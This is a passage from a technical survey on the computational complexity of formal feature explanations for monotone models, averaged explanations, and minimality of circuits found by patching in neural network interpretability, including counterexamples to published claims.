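An exception is an input that matches the explanation but gets a different prediction. Anchor is designed to find explanations that hold only with high probability, so it allows some exceptions. Still, the guaranteed explanations were about as short as Anchor's and took far fewer runs to find. Both datasets have few features, which limits how long any explanation can be.

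When a model is slow, running it takes up nearly all the time needed to find an explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues also explained predictions of cars' fuel economy made by COMET, a system that makes a neural network's output monotone. The average run took 105.92 seconds, of which MonoXP's own calculations took 0.02 seconds.

### Listing every explanation

If the features are divided into a fixed part and a free part, either the fixed part is sufficient or the free part is contrastive. MonoXP uses this fact to list all the subset-minimal sets of both kinds. A satisfiability solver finds a division, and the program runs the model on the low and high copies to see which case applies. It then shrinks the sufficient or contrastive part to a subset-minimal set and adds a condition that excludes divisions that could lead to the same set again. The list is complete when the solver finds no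 more divisions. The student's A has one subset-minimal sufficient set and two subset-minimal contrastive sets, so the solver runs four times and finds no division on the fourth.

The solver may take a long time to find the next division, and no other method can guarantee finding every new explanation quickly unless P = NP. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prediction by a monotone model with n features has more than n/2 subset-minimal sufficient sets.

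The proof starts from a logical formula with k variables, made of brackets joined by AND, in which no condition appears in every bracket. The model has 2k features, one for each variable and one for its negation. It outputs 1 if both features of some variable are 1, or if the features that are 1 make every bracket true. When all the features are 1, each of the k pairs is a subset-minimal sufficient set. Any other such set contains no complete pair, so it never makes a variable both true and false, and it must make the formula true. An explanation other than the k pairs therefore exists exactly when the formula can be true.

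The list may also be very long. If a model outputs 1 whenever at least 10 of its 20 yes-or-no features are 1, its prediction for the all-ones input has 184,756 subset-minimal sufficient sets.

### Explanations that hold with high probability

If only a given share of completions has to keep the prediction, greedy deletion can stop before it reaches a subset-minimal set in some models, such as decision trees. Arenas and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a monotone model with yes-or-no features. For these models, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time if a program can quickly count the completions the model accepts.

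Suppose the model accepts the input. Freeing a feature whose value is 0 can only raise the share of accepted completions, and freeing a feature whose value is 1 can only lower it. A program can therefore free all the zeros first. Among the remaining features, the test is monotone, so one pass is enough. Arenas and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need this order because it restarts after each removal.

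The earlier example x1 OR NOT x2 shows why the order matters in a single pass. Replacing x2 with its negation makes the model monotone and changes the input from (1,1) to (1,0). With a required share of 0.6, a pass that starts with the first feature keeps it unnecessarily, while a pass that starts with the second feature, now 0, correctly frees both.

The counting condition holds for monotone decision trees, and for monotone decision diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice. It does not hold in general for linear units or neural networks, because exact counting is #P-complete for them. Finding a smallest set is still hard, even for monotone trees, if the required share is part of the input. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether it is hard for monotone trees at every fixed share below 1.

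### Why the smallest set is still hard to find

A check takes only one or two runs, so the remaining difficulty is choosing among the sets. This lowers the search for a smallest sufficient set from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP, but not to P. El Harzli and colleagues prove that finding smallest sufficient and contrastive sets is NP-complete for monotone networks of step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Their proof turns Set Cover into a network much like the one for the applicant's documents.

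They then state that the difficulty disappears if all the weights are non-negative and every activation function is continuous, non-decreasing and differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU and most other activation functions in use have these properties.

To find a contrastive set for an approved applicant, the algorithm lowers each feature on its own to its minimum and records the network's score. It then sorts the features from lowest score to highest and lowers them cumulatively in that order until the prediction changes. The lowered features form the contrastive set. With n features, this takes about 2n runs of the network.

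For additive models, the exchange argument proved that ranking works because a feature's harm did not depend on the others. El Harzli and colleagues try to replace additivity with a lemma about the derivative of the network's output N:

∂N/∂x_i = B_i · G(x).

Here B_i is a fixed number for each feature, and G(x) is the same for all features. If this were true, the features would affect the output in the same proportions whatever their values, and a single ranking would be enough.

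The proof of the lemma works layer by layer. A single unit that computes σ(w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b) satisfies the lemma, with B_i = w_i. In a larger network, the derivative is a sum over the hidden units, and each hidden unit j has its own coefficients B_i^j. At this step, the proof sets B_i equal to B_i^j, as if every hidden unit had the same coefficients, but in general they differ. One unit may depend only on income and another only on savings, and then there is no fixed proportion between the two features.

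### A counterexample

The following counterexample does not come from the literature, but it is small enough to check by hand. A graph has seven points: a centre c, three points a1, a2 and a3 that are each joined to c, and three points b1, b2 and b3, each joined to the a with the same number. Each point is a feature between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden unit for each of the six lines and computes

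N(x) = sum over all lines u–v of ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1).

The model outputs 1 if N(x) is at least 1/2. All its weights are 0 or 1, so it meets both conditions. When every feature is 0 or 1, N(x) is the number of lines whose two ends are both 1. When all seven features are 1, N(x) is 6, so the model predicts 1.

| Feature lowered to 0 | Score |
|---|---|
| c | 3 |
| a1, a2 or a3 | 4 |
| b1, b2 or b3 | 5 |

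The algorithm therefore lowers c first, which reduces the score to 3, and then a1, a2 and a3, which reduce it to 2, 1 and 0. The prediction changes only when the score reaches 0, so the algorithm returns four features. But lowering a1, a2 and a3 is enough, because every line has one of them at an end. No two features are enough, because the lines a1–b1, a2–b2 and a3–b3 share no points. The algorithm's answer is not even subset-minimal, because c is unnecessary. Ranking the features again after each step would not help, because c would still come first.

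No other ranking method can fix the theorem unless P = NP. For any graph, lowering a set of features changes this network's prediction exactly when the set contains at least one endpoint of every edge. Finding a smallest contrastive set therefore means finding a smallest vertex cover, so the problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and non-negative weights.

A different threshold gives the same result for sufficient sets. Suppose the network outputs 1 if the score is at least k(k−1)/2 − 1/2, and all features are again 1. In the worst case for a set S, every feature outside S is 0, and the score is the number of lines inside S. A set of k points has k(k−1)/2 lines inside it if every two of its points are connected, and fewer otherwise. So a sufficient set of at most k features exists exactly when the graph contains k mutually connected points. Deciding whether it does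 is the Clique problem, so limiting the size of the explanation is unlikely to make the search fixed-parameter tractable.

El Harzli and colleagues' algorithm for sufficient sets starts with all features at their lowest values. It then restores each feature alone to its original value and ranks the features by the resulting scores. In this network, no feature can activate a line by itself, so all the scores are 0 and the order is arbitrary.

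The paper's two theorems also conflict, since both can be true only if P = NP. In the networks from the hardness proof, the step functions receive only whole numbers when the inputs are yes-or-no. Replacing each step with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring whole numbers therefore changes no predictions. The ramp is continuous, so the ranking theorem would apply to the same networks that the hardness theorem covers.

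The conference version, *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), contains the same lemma and theorems, and its web page showed no correction in November 2026. The error also undermines the paper's claim that one can quickly compute a prediction's robustness, measured as the smallest number of features that must change to alter the prediction.

### When ranking does work

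The lemma holds if the output is a function g of one weighted sum of the features, N(x) = g(w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n), and g never decreases. Logistic regression has this form, and so does a network with a single unit in its first hidden layer. The harm of each feature is then its weight multiplied by the distance to its worst value, and the exchange argument applies.

Even then, the program should rank features by these harms, whereas the published algorithm ranks them by the network's output. For example, suppose that g caps the total at 6 in the earlier linear unit, which has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6. With all four features present, removing any one leaves the output at 6, so all the features tie. The algorithm may then remove the features with weights 1, 2 and 3 to change the prediction, although removing those with weights 5 and 1 would be enough.

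| Task for one input | Any ReLU network | Monotone ReLU network | Monotone function of one weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | coNP-complete | one or two runs | one or two runs |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient set | one hard check per feature | two runs per feature | two runs per feature |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | complete for the second level | NP-complete | sort the features |
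| Find a smallest contrastive set | NP-complete | NP-complete | sort the features |

For other monotone networks, ranking can still serve as a heuristic. Running greedy deletion on its answer then guarantees a subset-minimal set, and in the counterexample this would remove c. The model usually runs fast enough for a program to repeat greedy deletion in a thousand different orders and keep the shortest result. If the user needs a smallest set, the procedure that alternates between a verifier and a hitting-set solver also works here, with one or two runs of the model replacing each verifier call, but the hitting-set problem can still take exponential time.

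### Explanations that list almost everything

Explanations can be quick to find but too long to be useful. El Harzli and colleagues trained a monotone network with 28 features on records from LendingClub, an online loan marketplace, to predict whether borrowers would repay. The contrastive sets contained 1.8 features on average and took 1.5 seconds to find, while the sufficient sets contained 27.6 and took 5 seconds. These averages are upper limits on the true minimum sizes because the ranking can miss smaller sets.

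A borrower learns almost nothing from a list of 27 or 28 out of 28 features. The duality between the two kinds of explanation helps explain how lists can get this long. If changing one feature is enough to flip the prediction, every sufficient set must contain that feature. So when many features can each flip the prediction on their own, the model has short contrastive sets and long sufficient ones. On a second dataset, a network used 276 features to predict how much feedback a blog page would receive, and changing one feature was always enough to move the prediction across the chosen threshold.

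The contrastive sets are more informative, but they may depend on extreme changes, such as a drop in income to the lowest value in the data. The sufficient sets must guarantee the prediction even if all the other features take such extreme values at once, including in combinations that no real borrower would have. Restricting each feature to a range around its actual value can make sufficient sets shorter. In a monotone model this takes no extra work, since the program just uses the ends of the narrower range.

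Sufficient sets are not always this long. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments, they averaged between one and two features.

### Making a model monotone

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. El Harzli and colleagues kept the weights non-negative by setting every negative weight to 0 after each training step.

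Under this restriction, a ReLU network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as a feature rises, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes. It therefore cannot represent diminishing returns or favour a balance between features. For example, if the network refuses one applicant with a high income and no savings and another with high savings and no income, it must also refuse an applicant halfway between the two.

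Activation functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, avoid this problem, but according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), poorly chosen starting weights can then make the training signal vanish. The paper develops an alternative that can approximate any monotone function without bounded activation functions.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes several other methods that do not require non-negative weights. One trains a network to output only positive numbers and integrates them, so the result must rise. Another limits how steeply the network can change. A third trains an ordinary network and then uses a solver to prove that it is monotone, and a fourth alternates between training and searching for violations to repair.

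Proving that a trained model is monotone is hard in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that it is as hard as verifying that a network's outputs stay within given limits, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. An existing verifier for such limits can prove monotonicity without modification. The proof is needed only once per model, whereas greedy deletion on an ordinary network needs a verifier call for every feature of every explanation.

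### The cost in accuracy

Making a model monotone reduces its accuracy only slightly if the constraints are true of the data. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of boosted-tree models of credit default with and without monotone constraints. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and 1,000,000 borrowers, the constraints usually reduced AUC by less than 0.2%, and often by no detectable amount. The reduction was larger on some other datasets. Constraints in the wrong direction, such as a rule that higher income must raise the risk of default, reduced AUC by between 2.5% and 21.2%.

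El Harzli and colleagues' networks lost more accuracy. Their loan model was right in 60% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the best published model, and their blog model had a typical error of 0.175, compared with 0.158. They attribute this to forcing the models to be monotone in every feature when the data is monotone in only some. The loan features include the applicant's address and postcode, which have no natural direction.

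The credit benchmark's finding that monotonicity has little downside therefore does not carry over to the explanation algorithm, which requires the model to be monotone in every feature. Practitioners usually constrain only the features whose direction they know. Most image and text models cannot meet the algorithm's requirement, since a brighter pixel, for example, may count for a class in one picture and against it in another.

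Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that explanations can be found efficiently only if the model is fully monotone. If a program can run the model but not inspect it, this seems right when the model is not monotone in many features. A few such features are manageable, because the program can try every combination of values for those that are free, setting the other free features to their worst values each time. Five such yes-or-no features multiply the number of runs by at most 32.

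## Is it easier to explain a model's behaviour on average?

Finding a subset-minimal explanation is easier for a model's average behaviour than for a single prediction. When a set of features has to preserve one prediction with high probability, greedy deletion can return a set that is not subset-minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that greedy deletion always returns a subset-minimal set when the requirement is averaged over inputs. If a dataset is used as the distribution of inputs, the search is fast for any model that a program can run, but a feature that only identifies each example then counts as a complete explanation. The guarantees about smallest sets require independent features.

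### From one input to the average

Suppose a program draws a random input z that agrees with x on the features in S. The *value* of S for x is the chance that the model gives both the same prediction:

v_x(S) = Pr(f(z) = f(x), given z_S = x_S).

The *average value* V(S) is the mean of v_x(S) over random inputs x. The set S is sufficient on average if V(S) is at least a chosen threshold δ. The table shows the values for f = x1 OR x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

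| Input | Prediction | Nothing fixed | x1 fixed | x2 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

For the input (0,1), fixing x1 at 0 lowers the value from 3/4 to 1/2, because it removes one way of getting the output 1. Greedy deletion can therefore keep an unnecessary feature, as with the earlier model x1 OR NOT x2. But the average rises with every feature fixed, because gains at the other inputs outweigh the loss at (0,1).

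The average can never fall, because it is the expected sum of the squared class probabilities, which more information cannot lower. To see this, take all the inputs that share the same values on S, and let p_j be the share of them with prediction j. Each input with prediction j has the value p_j, so the average value in the group is the sum of the p_j². Fixing another feature splits the group, and the average of several squares is at least the square of the average. For two classes and a yes-or-no feature, the gain in each group is

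2q(1 − q)(a − b)²,

where q is the chance that the feature is 1, and a and b are the chances of output 1 when the feature is 1 and 0. For x1 in the example, this is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/2)² = 0.125. The argument works for any distribution, whether or not the features are independent.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, studied the same quantity. They showed that for decision trees it equals 1 minus the average Gini index, a standard measure of how mixed the predictions in a leaf are. Their results also imply that if V(S) is 0.9, someone who sees only the features in S and always guesses the most common prediction for those values is wrong between 5% and 10% of the time.

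For contrastive sets, the features in S vary and the rest stay fixed. The average contrastive value is the chance that the prediction changes. It equals 1 − V(features outside S), so it also never falls as S grows. In the example, it is 0 when no features vary, 0.25 when one varies and 0.375 when both vary, so no set can meet a threshold above 0.375. For any model with two classes, the maximum is at most 1/2.

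For the input (0,1) alone, the contrastive value is 1/2 when x2 is free and 1/4 when both features are free. Bassan and colleagues instead give the probabilities that the prediction stays the same, but they correctly conclude that the value for a single input can fall when more features are freed.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

A function v on sets is *supermodular*, with increasing returns, if whenever S is contained in S' and feature i is in neither,

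v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S' ∪ {i}) − v(S').

It is *submodular*, with diminishing returns, if the inequality is always reversed. In the example, fixing x1 adds 0.125 to the average value when nothing else is fixed, and 0.25 when x2 is already fixed. Freeing x1 adds 0.25 to the average contrastive value when nothing else is free, and 0.125 when x2 is already free.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model follows this pattern if its features are independent. This doesn't hold for single inputs, where returns can increase or diminish. At (0,0) they increase, because fixing x1 adds 1/4 when x2 is free and 1/2 when x2 is already fixed. At (1,1) they diminish, because the same step adds 1/4 when x2 is free and 0 when it is fixed.

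| | One input | Average, any distribution | Average, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient value | can fall as the set grows | never falls | never falls, supermodular |
| Contrastive value | can fall as the set grows | never falls | never falls, submodular |

Dependence between features can reverse the pattern. In Bassan and colleagues' example, the model outputs x1, and the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Fixing x2 raises the average value from 0.52 to 0.60, because x2 carries information about x1. Fixing x2 adds nothing once x1 is fixed. Features that carry the same information can substitute for each other, so fixing one reduces the gain from fixing another.

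### Irreducible sets in polynomial time

The average never falls as features are added, so one pass of greedy deletion gives a subset-minimal set, and the pass is fast whenever V(S) is fast to compute.

For a decision tree with independent features, a program can calculate the chance that a random input x and a second input z get the same class when z shares x's values for the features in S and has its other values redrawn. For each pair of leaves with the same class, the program calculates the chance that x reaches one leaf and z the other. For each feature in S, it uses the chance that a single shared value satisfies both leaves. For each of the other features, it multiplies two separate chances. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 10,000 such pairs. For a single input, finding a subset-minimal probabilistic set is hard even for trees with uniformly distributed features.

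For other models, Bassan and colleagues replace the distribution with a dataset. The program runs the model once on each example and stores the predictions. To compute V(S), it groups the examples by their values on S and counts the predictions in each group. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, greedy deletion takes 10,000 runs of the model and 100 rounds of grouping.

The strict definition of a global explanation allows only one subset-minimal set, but many sets may be subset-minimal on average. For example, if a model outputs the majority value of 21 random bits, all 352,716 sets of eleven features are subset-minimal on average for a suitable threshold.

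### How close to the smallest set?

To look for small sets, Bassan and colleagues use greedy addition. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the value most, until the set meets the threshold. (The pseudocode in the paper stops one feature too early, and the pseudocode for deletion can also stop before it has removed every unnecessary feature.)

Greedy addition suits contrastive sets because a feature adds less the larger the set it joins. Wolsey (1982) proved in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem* that the greedy set is then larger than the smallest set by at most a logarithmic factor. Suppose some k features are enough to meet the threshold. Adding all k to the current set would close the remaining gap to the threshold, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it alone. If k is 5, each step leaves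 at most 80% of the gap, and less than 1% remains after 21 steps. *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gives the same argument for Set Cover, where the gap is the number of elements not yet covered. For a dataset D with independent features, Bassan and colleagues state a factor proportional to ln |D|.

This guarantee is of little use for datasets, because features in a dataset are exactly independent only if every combination of their values occurs. With n features that each take at least two values, the dataset needs at least 2^n examples. The FICO HELOC data has 23 features, so it would need at least 8.4 million examples, but it has only 10,459. If a dataset does meet the condition, n is at most 1.44 × ln |D|, so even the set of all features is within a logarithmic factor of the size of the smallest non-empty set. The guarantee is more useful for decision trees with independent features, where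 the program can compute the average exactly without a dataset.

Greedy addition suits sufficient sets less well, because with increasing returns, features that are valuable together can seem worthless when added one at a time. Bassan and colleagues state a guarantee that depends on the *curvature*, a measure of how much a feature's gain depends on what is already in the set. Their proof assumes that every feature the model uses raises the average value on its own. This is false for the model "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1", whose average value is 0.5 with neither feature fixed, 0.5 with only one fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

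A slightly larger model, which does not come from the literature, shows that the guarantee itself fails. Take twelve independent random bits and the model

f = (exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1) OR (x3 AND x4 AND … AND x12).

Fixing x1 and x2 gives an average value of 0.999, since the ten other features are all 1 in only one of 1,024 cases. Fixing one feature never raises the average far above 0.5, so with δ = 0.9 the smallest set has two members. But fixing x1 or x2 alone doesn't raise the average at all, while fixing any of the other ten raises it slightly. Greedy addition picks those ten first, which brings the average to only about 0.5005, so it has to add x1 and x2 as well and returns all twelve features. With a hundred features in the second bracket, it would return 102 instead of two. Greedy deletion finds {1,2} whatever order it tries the features in, because removing x1 or x2 lowers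 the average to about 0.5.

The published formula for curvature seems to invert a ratio. It divides the gain from adding a feature last by the gain from adding it first. With increasing returns, this ratio is never below 1, so the formula would guarantee sets close to the smallest size for every two-class model.

If δ = 1, a simpler guarantee holds for any dataset. A set of features then fails only if two examples have the same values on those features but get different predictions. Each feature separates some of the pairs with different predictions, so the task is Set Cover with those pairs as the elements. The greedy algorithm, which repeatedly chooses the feature that separates the most remaining pairs, finds a set within a factor of about 2 ln |D| of the smallest. For 10,000 examples the factor is about 18, which is a weak guarantee, though greedy covers are often much better than the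 worst case.

### A feature that identifies each example

Suppose a dataset contains eight loan applicants, one for each combination of guarantor, income and savings, and each has a different application number. The lender's model, x1 OR (x2 AND x3), ignores the number. But fixing the number leaves one applicant in each group, which gives an average value of 1, while fixing the guarantor gives only 0.81. The application number is therefore a smallest sufficient set, and greedy addition picks it first.

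Exact incomes and timestamps cause the same problem, and a few coarser features can cause it in combination. Four features with 20 values each have 160,000 combinations, so most applicants in a dataset of 10,000 could have a combination that no other applicant shares. Because the calculation uses only a table of inputs and predictions, it cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely identifies the row.

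Researchers encountered this problem earlier with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) reports that values conditioned on data are "highly sensitive to data sparsity". *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an experiment in which conditioning on a finite dataset gave an irrelevant feature as much credit as the two relevant ones.

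One remedy is to stop an example from counting as evidence for itself. Dasgupta and colleagues compare each example only with the others in its group and give it a score of 0 if there are none. They tested this on explanations of film-review classifications that highlighted every word of the review. These explanations are perfectly sufficient by definition, but they scored 0 because no two were the same. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that if such explanations never repeat, no method can tell from a finite sample whether they are sufficient. Even when explanations repeat, many examples may be needed. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, whose true score was 1, the estimate took 4,300 examples to reach 0.9.

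This correction removes the guarantee for greedy deletion, because adding the application number to a good set lowers the set's score to 0. Sorting values into broad bins before grouping keeps the guarantee and makes groups larger, but the bins must be broad enough that most groups contain several examples.

### Comparing examples or mixing them

Another way to test whether the model uses a feature is to run it on a mixture of two examples, with the features in S taken from x and the rest from a second example z. Changing the application number then never affects the prediction, so the number gets no credit. Comparing and mixing give the same values when features are independent, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the values typically differ for real data.

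Mixing can also make the average fall. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains only the examples (0,0) and (1,1). Both get the prediction 0, so the average is 1 with nothing fixed. If x1 is fixed and the examples are mixed, half the combinations are (0,1) or (1,0), which get the prediction 1, and the average falls to 1/2. Users therefore have to choose between a test that guarantees an irreducible set but may describe only the data, and one that describes the model itself but lacks that guarantee.

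The distinction also weakens the paper's contrast between averages and single inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal set for one input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even if the dataset has only one example. But their proofs mix the input with that example, while their fast algorithm for averages compares examples. The proofs set δ = 1, and greedy deletion would be fast there if the program compared examples in the one-input case too, because fixing more features can only reduce the number of examples that have to agree. The result for decision trees with independent features is a fairer comparison, because mixing and comparing are equivalent in that case.

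Bassan and colleagues also state that, for a single input, no fast algorithm can find a set whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest. This follows for contrastive sets because even deciding whether one exists is hard. But it cannot be literally true for sufficient sets, because the set of all n features is always sufficient and is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty sufficient set.

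### What an average can hide

A high average may hide failures on individual decisions. Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants. If no features are fixed, the average value is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the empty set passes at δ = 0.9, even though its value for a refused applicant is only 0.05. An average explanation may help an auditor see which features account for most of a model's behaviour, but it cannot justify a particular refusal. Reporting the average separately for each class would reveal this problem, but could still miss some failures within a class.

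Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, study a global explanation without this weakness. They look for conditions that are as general as possible and guarantee a class for every input that meets them.

The averaged approach has also had little practical testing. In March 2026, Yang described earlier work on it as "purely theoretical" and set out to evaluate the approach on decision trees and circuit-based models.

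### Open questions

Bassan and colleagues ask whether simpler models, such as trees and linear models, allow stronger guarantees. They also ask how to still guarantee minimality when a program can only estimate the average from random samples, as Subercaseaux and colleagues do for linear models. When a set's value is close to δ, a small error in the estimate can make the program drop a necessary feature or keep an unnecessary one.

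Their third question is whether other measures have the same properties. They mention *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers use it to compare a circuit's output with the full network's. For features, KL divergence has these properties if the program compares the model's output probabilities for each input with the average probabilities over all inputs that share the fixed features. Standard facts about entropy imply that the average divergence never rises as more features are fixed. They also imply that, if the features are independent, fixing a feature reduces the average divergence by more when others are already fixed.

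This does not settle the question for circuits, because patching a network with activations from another input is a form of mixing. The example with (0,0) and (1,1) applies directly if the components are the two input neurons. Keeping neither neuron preserves all the predictions in the dataset, but keeping one changes half of them. So averaging over inputs is not enough to make a faithfulness test monotone.

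## When does removing components one by one give a minimal circuit?

Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. The usual tests for circuits are not monotone, because components can cancel each other. Deletion may then keep a hundred components when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues give a condition that makes a test monotone, but networks with several layers can rarely meet it. A guarantee for a whole region of inputs also requires a slow verifier call for each component.

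### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components that all feed one output gate. The gate computes the exclusive or (XOR) of its signals, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Signal |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | always 0 |

The full network outputs x2, because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. A removed component sends 0, and a circuit passes the test if it outputs x2 on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass.

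| Grade | Requirement, besides passing | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | fails without one known component | all six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | fails without any single component | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | no proper subset passes | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Smallest | no passing circuit has fewer components | {v1} | 1 |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v1, but it is not locally minimal because v6 does nothing. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} fails if it loses any one component, yet it passes if it loses v2 and v3 together. The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, is also locally minimal.

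Greedy deletion does badly on this network. It removes only v6, whatever order it follows and however many passes it makes, because removing any one of the other five components changes the output.

### Finding a breaking point in a few checks

Adolfi and colleagues describe a fast search for a quasi-minimal circuit. The investigator lists the components in some order and considers removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The full network passes the test and the empty circuit fails it, so at some step, removing one more component must turn a passing circuit into a failing one. Binary search finds such a step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, and the component removed at that step is its *breaking point*.

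In the XOR network, suppose the list runs from v6 down to v1.

| Number removed | Components left | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v1 to v6 | x2 | pass |
| 1 | v1 to v5 | x2 | pass |
| 2 | v1 to v4 | x1 | fail |
| 3 | v1, v2, v3 | x2 | pass |
| 4 | v1, v2 | x1 XOR x2 | fail |
| 5 | v1 | x2 | pass |
| 6 | none | 0 | fail |

The search first tries removing three components, which passes, and then four, which fails. It then returns {v1, v2, v3} with v3 as the breaking point. The test is not monotone, since the results alternate between pass and fail along the list, but the search only needs one switch from pass to fail. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of components. A network with 34 components takes at most six checks, and one with a million takes about 20.

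The user learns that the circuit reproduces the behaviour and that it would fail without v3, but not whether the other components are needed. In this example, the search misses {v1}, which two more removals would reach. If the list starts with v1 instead, the search returns the full network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to make smaller circuits more likely.

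The breaking point is also necessary only within the circuit, and the full network may still work without it if other components can do the same job. Adolfi and colleagues argue that heuristics that remove one component at a time are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits they find often include unnecessary parts.

### One pass or several

If a test is not monotone, a component that the algorithm kept early in the pass may become unnecessary later. Suppose components a and b each send 1 to the output, c sends −1, and the output fires if the total is at least 1. The full network fires because its total is 1. Greedy deletion in the order a, b, c keeps a, because the total without it is 0, and keeps b for the same reason. It then drops c, which raises the total to 2. The result is {a, b}, but either component alone is enough to make the output fire,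 so the circuit has no breaking point and is not even quasi-minimal.

A second pass drops a and leaves {b}. Hadad and colleagues therefore also consider an algorithm that repeats the pass until a pass removes nothing, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component.

| Procedure | Checks for n components | Checks for n = 72 | Result with any test | Result with a monotone test |
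|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | at most 7 | quasi-minimal | quasi-minimal |
| One deletion pass | n | 72 | passes the test | subset-minimal |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n+1)/2 | up to 2,628 | locally minimal | subset-minimal |

With a monotone test, the argument given earlier for features also applies here, so a second pass would remove nothing. Without a monotone test, even repeated passes can leave a circuit far larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that outputs its input x, a number between 0 and 1. One hidden component passes x on to the output. The others come in pairs that cancel, because both components in a pair compute ReLU(x) but one is added to the output and the other is subtracted. If there are fifty pairs, removing any one of the 101 hidden components changes the output, so deletion keeps them all, although the one that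 passes on x would be enough.

### Why ordinary patching tests are not monotone

In these examples, a circuit fails when it contains only half of a cancelling pair. Niels and Iván give a simpler case with three components. Component A performs the task alone, another always outputs +1, and the third always outputs −1. If removed components are replaced with zeros, {A} passes, {A, +1} fails, and {A, +1, −1} passes again. If the investigator treats the two constant components as one, deletion removes them together. Whether a circuit counts as locally minimal can therefore depend on how finely the investigator divides the network.

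Patching with averages solves this problem, because a component that always outputs 1 has an average of 1. It does not solve the problem with the ReLU pairs. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of ReLU(x) is 1/2. Replacing one member of a pair with this average changes the output from x to either 1/2 or 2x − 1/2, but replacing both leaves it at x.

Patching with zeros gives a monotone test if removing a component can never raise the output. This holds when hidden neurons never output negative numbers and all their outgoing weights are non-negative, much as in the monotone networks described earlier. Adding a neuron then can only move the circuit's output closer to the full network's, without exceeding it. Ordinary networks have both positive and negative weights, so patching them with zeros may not give a monotone test.

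### A condition that makes the test monotone

Hadad and colleagues obtain a monotone test by requiring more of each circuit. The circuit must stay within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in one region, whichever patches it receives. The possible patches are all the activations that the network can produce from inputs in a second region, called the patching region. The test is monotone if two conditions hold:

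- The patching region contains the input region.
- The activations are *closed under concatenation*. If some components take their activations from a run on one input in the patching region and the rest from a run on another, then a single input in that region must be able to produce the same combination.

Suppose that a circuit passes and we add component i to it. On an input z, component i now computes its own value instead of receiving a patch. Since z is also in the patching region, that value is a possible patch. By closure, it can occur together with any patches for the components still outside the circuit. The smaller circuit passes with this combination of patches, so the larger one passes too.

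Closure is a strict requirement. The two members of a ReLU pair always have the same activation, so no input gives one 0 and the other 1. Without closure, a test can fail to be monotone even if it covers whole regions of inputs and patches. In the network that outputs x, the circuit containing only the component that passes on x succeeds, because both members of each pair are patched from the same input and cancel. Adding one member of a pair to the circuit makes the output wrong, because that member responds to x while its partner is still patched from the other input.

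Closure is even harder to satisfy when the components span several layers, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Closure would require each first-layer pattern to occur with every pattern that the second layer can produce, but it can only occur with one. The second layer and everything after it would therefore have to be constant throughout the patching region. So the condition is only useful if all the components under study are in one layer and can vary independently.

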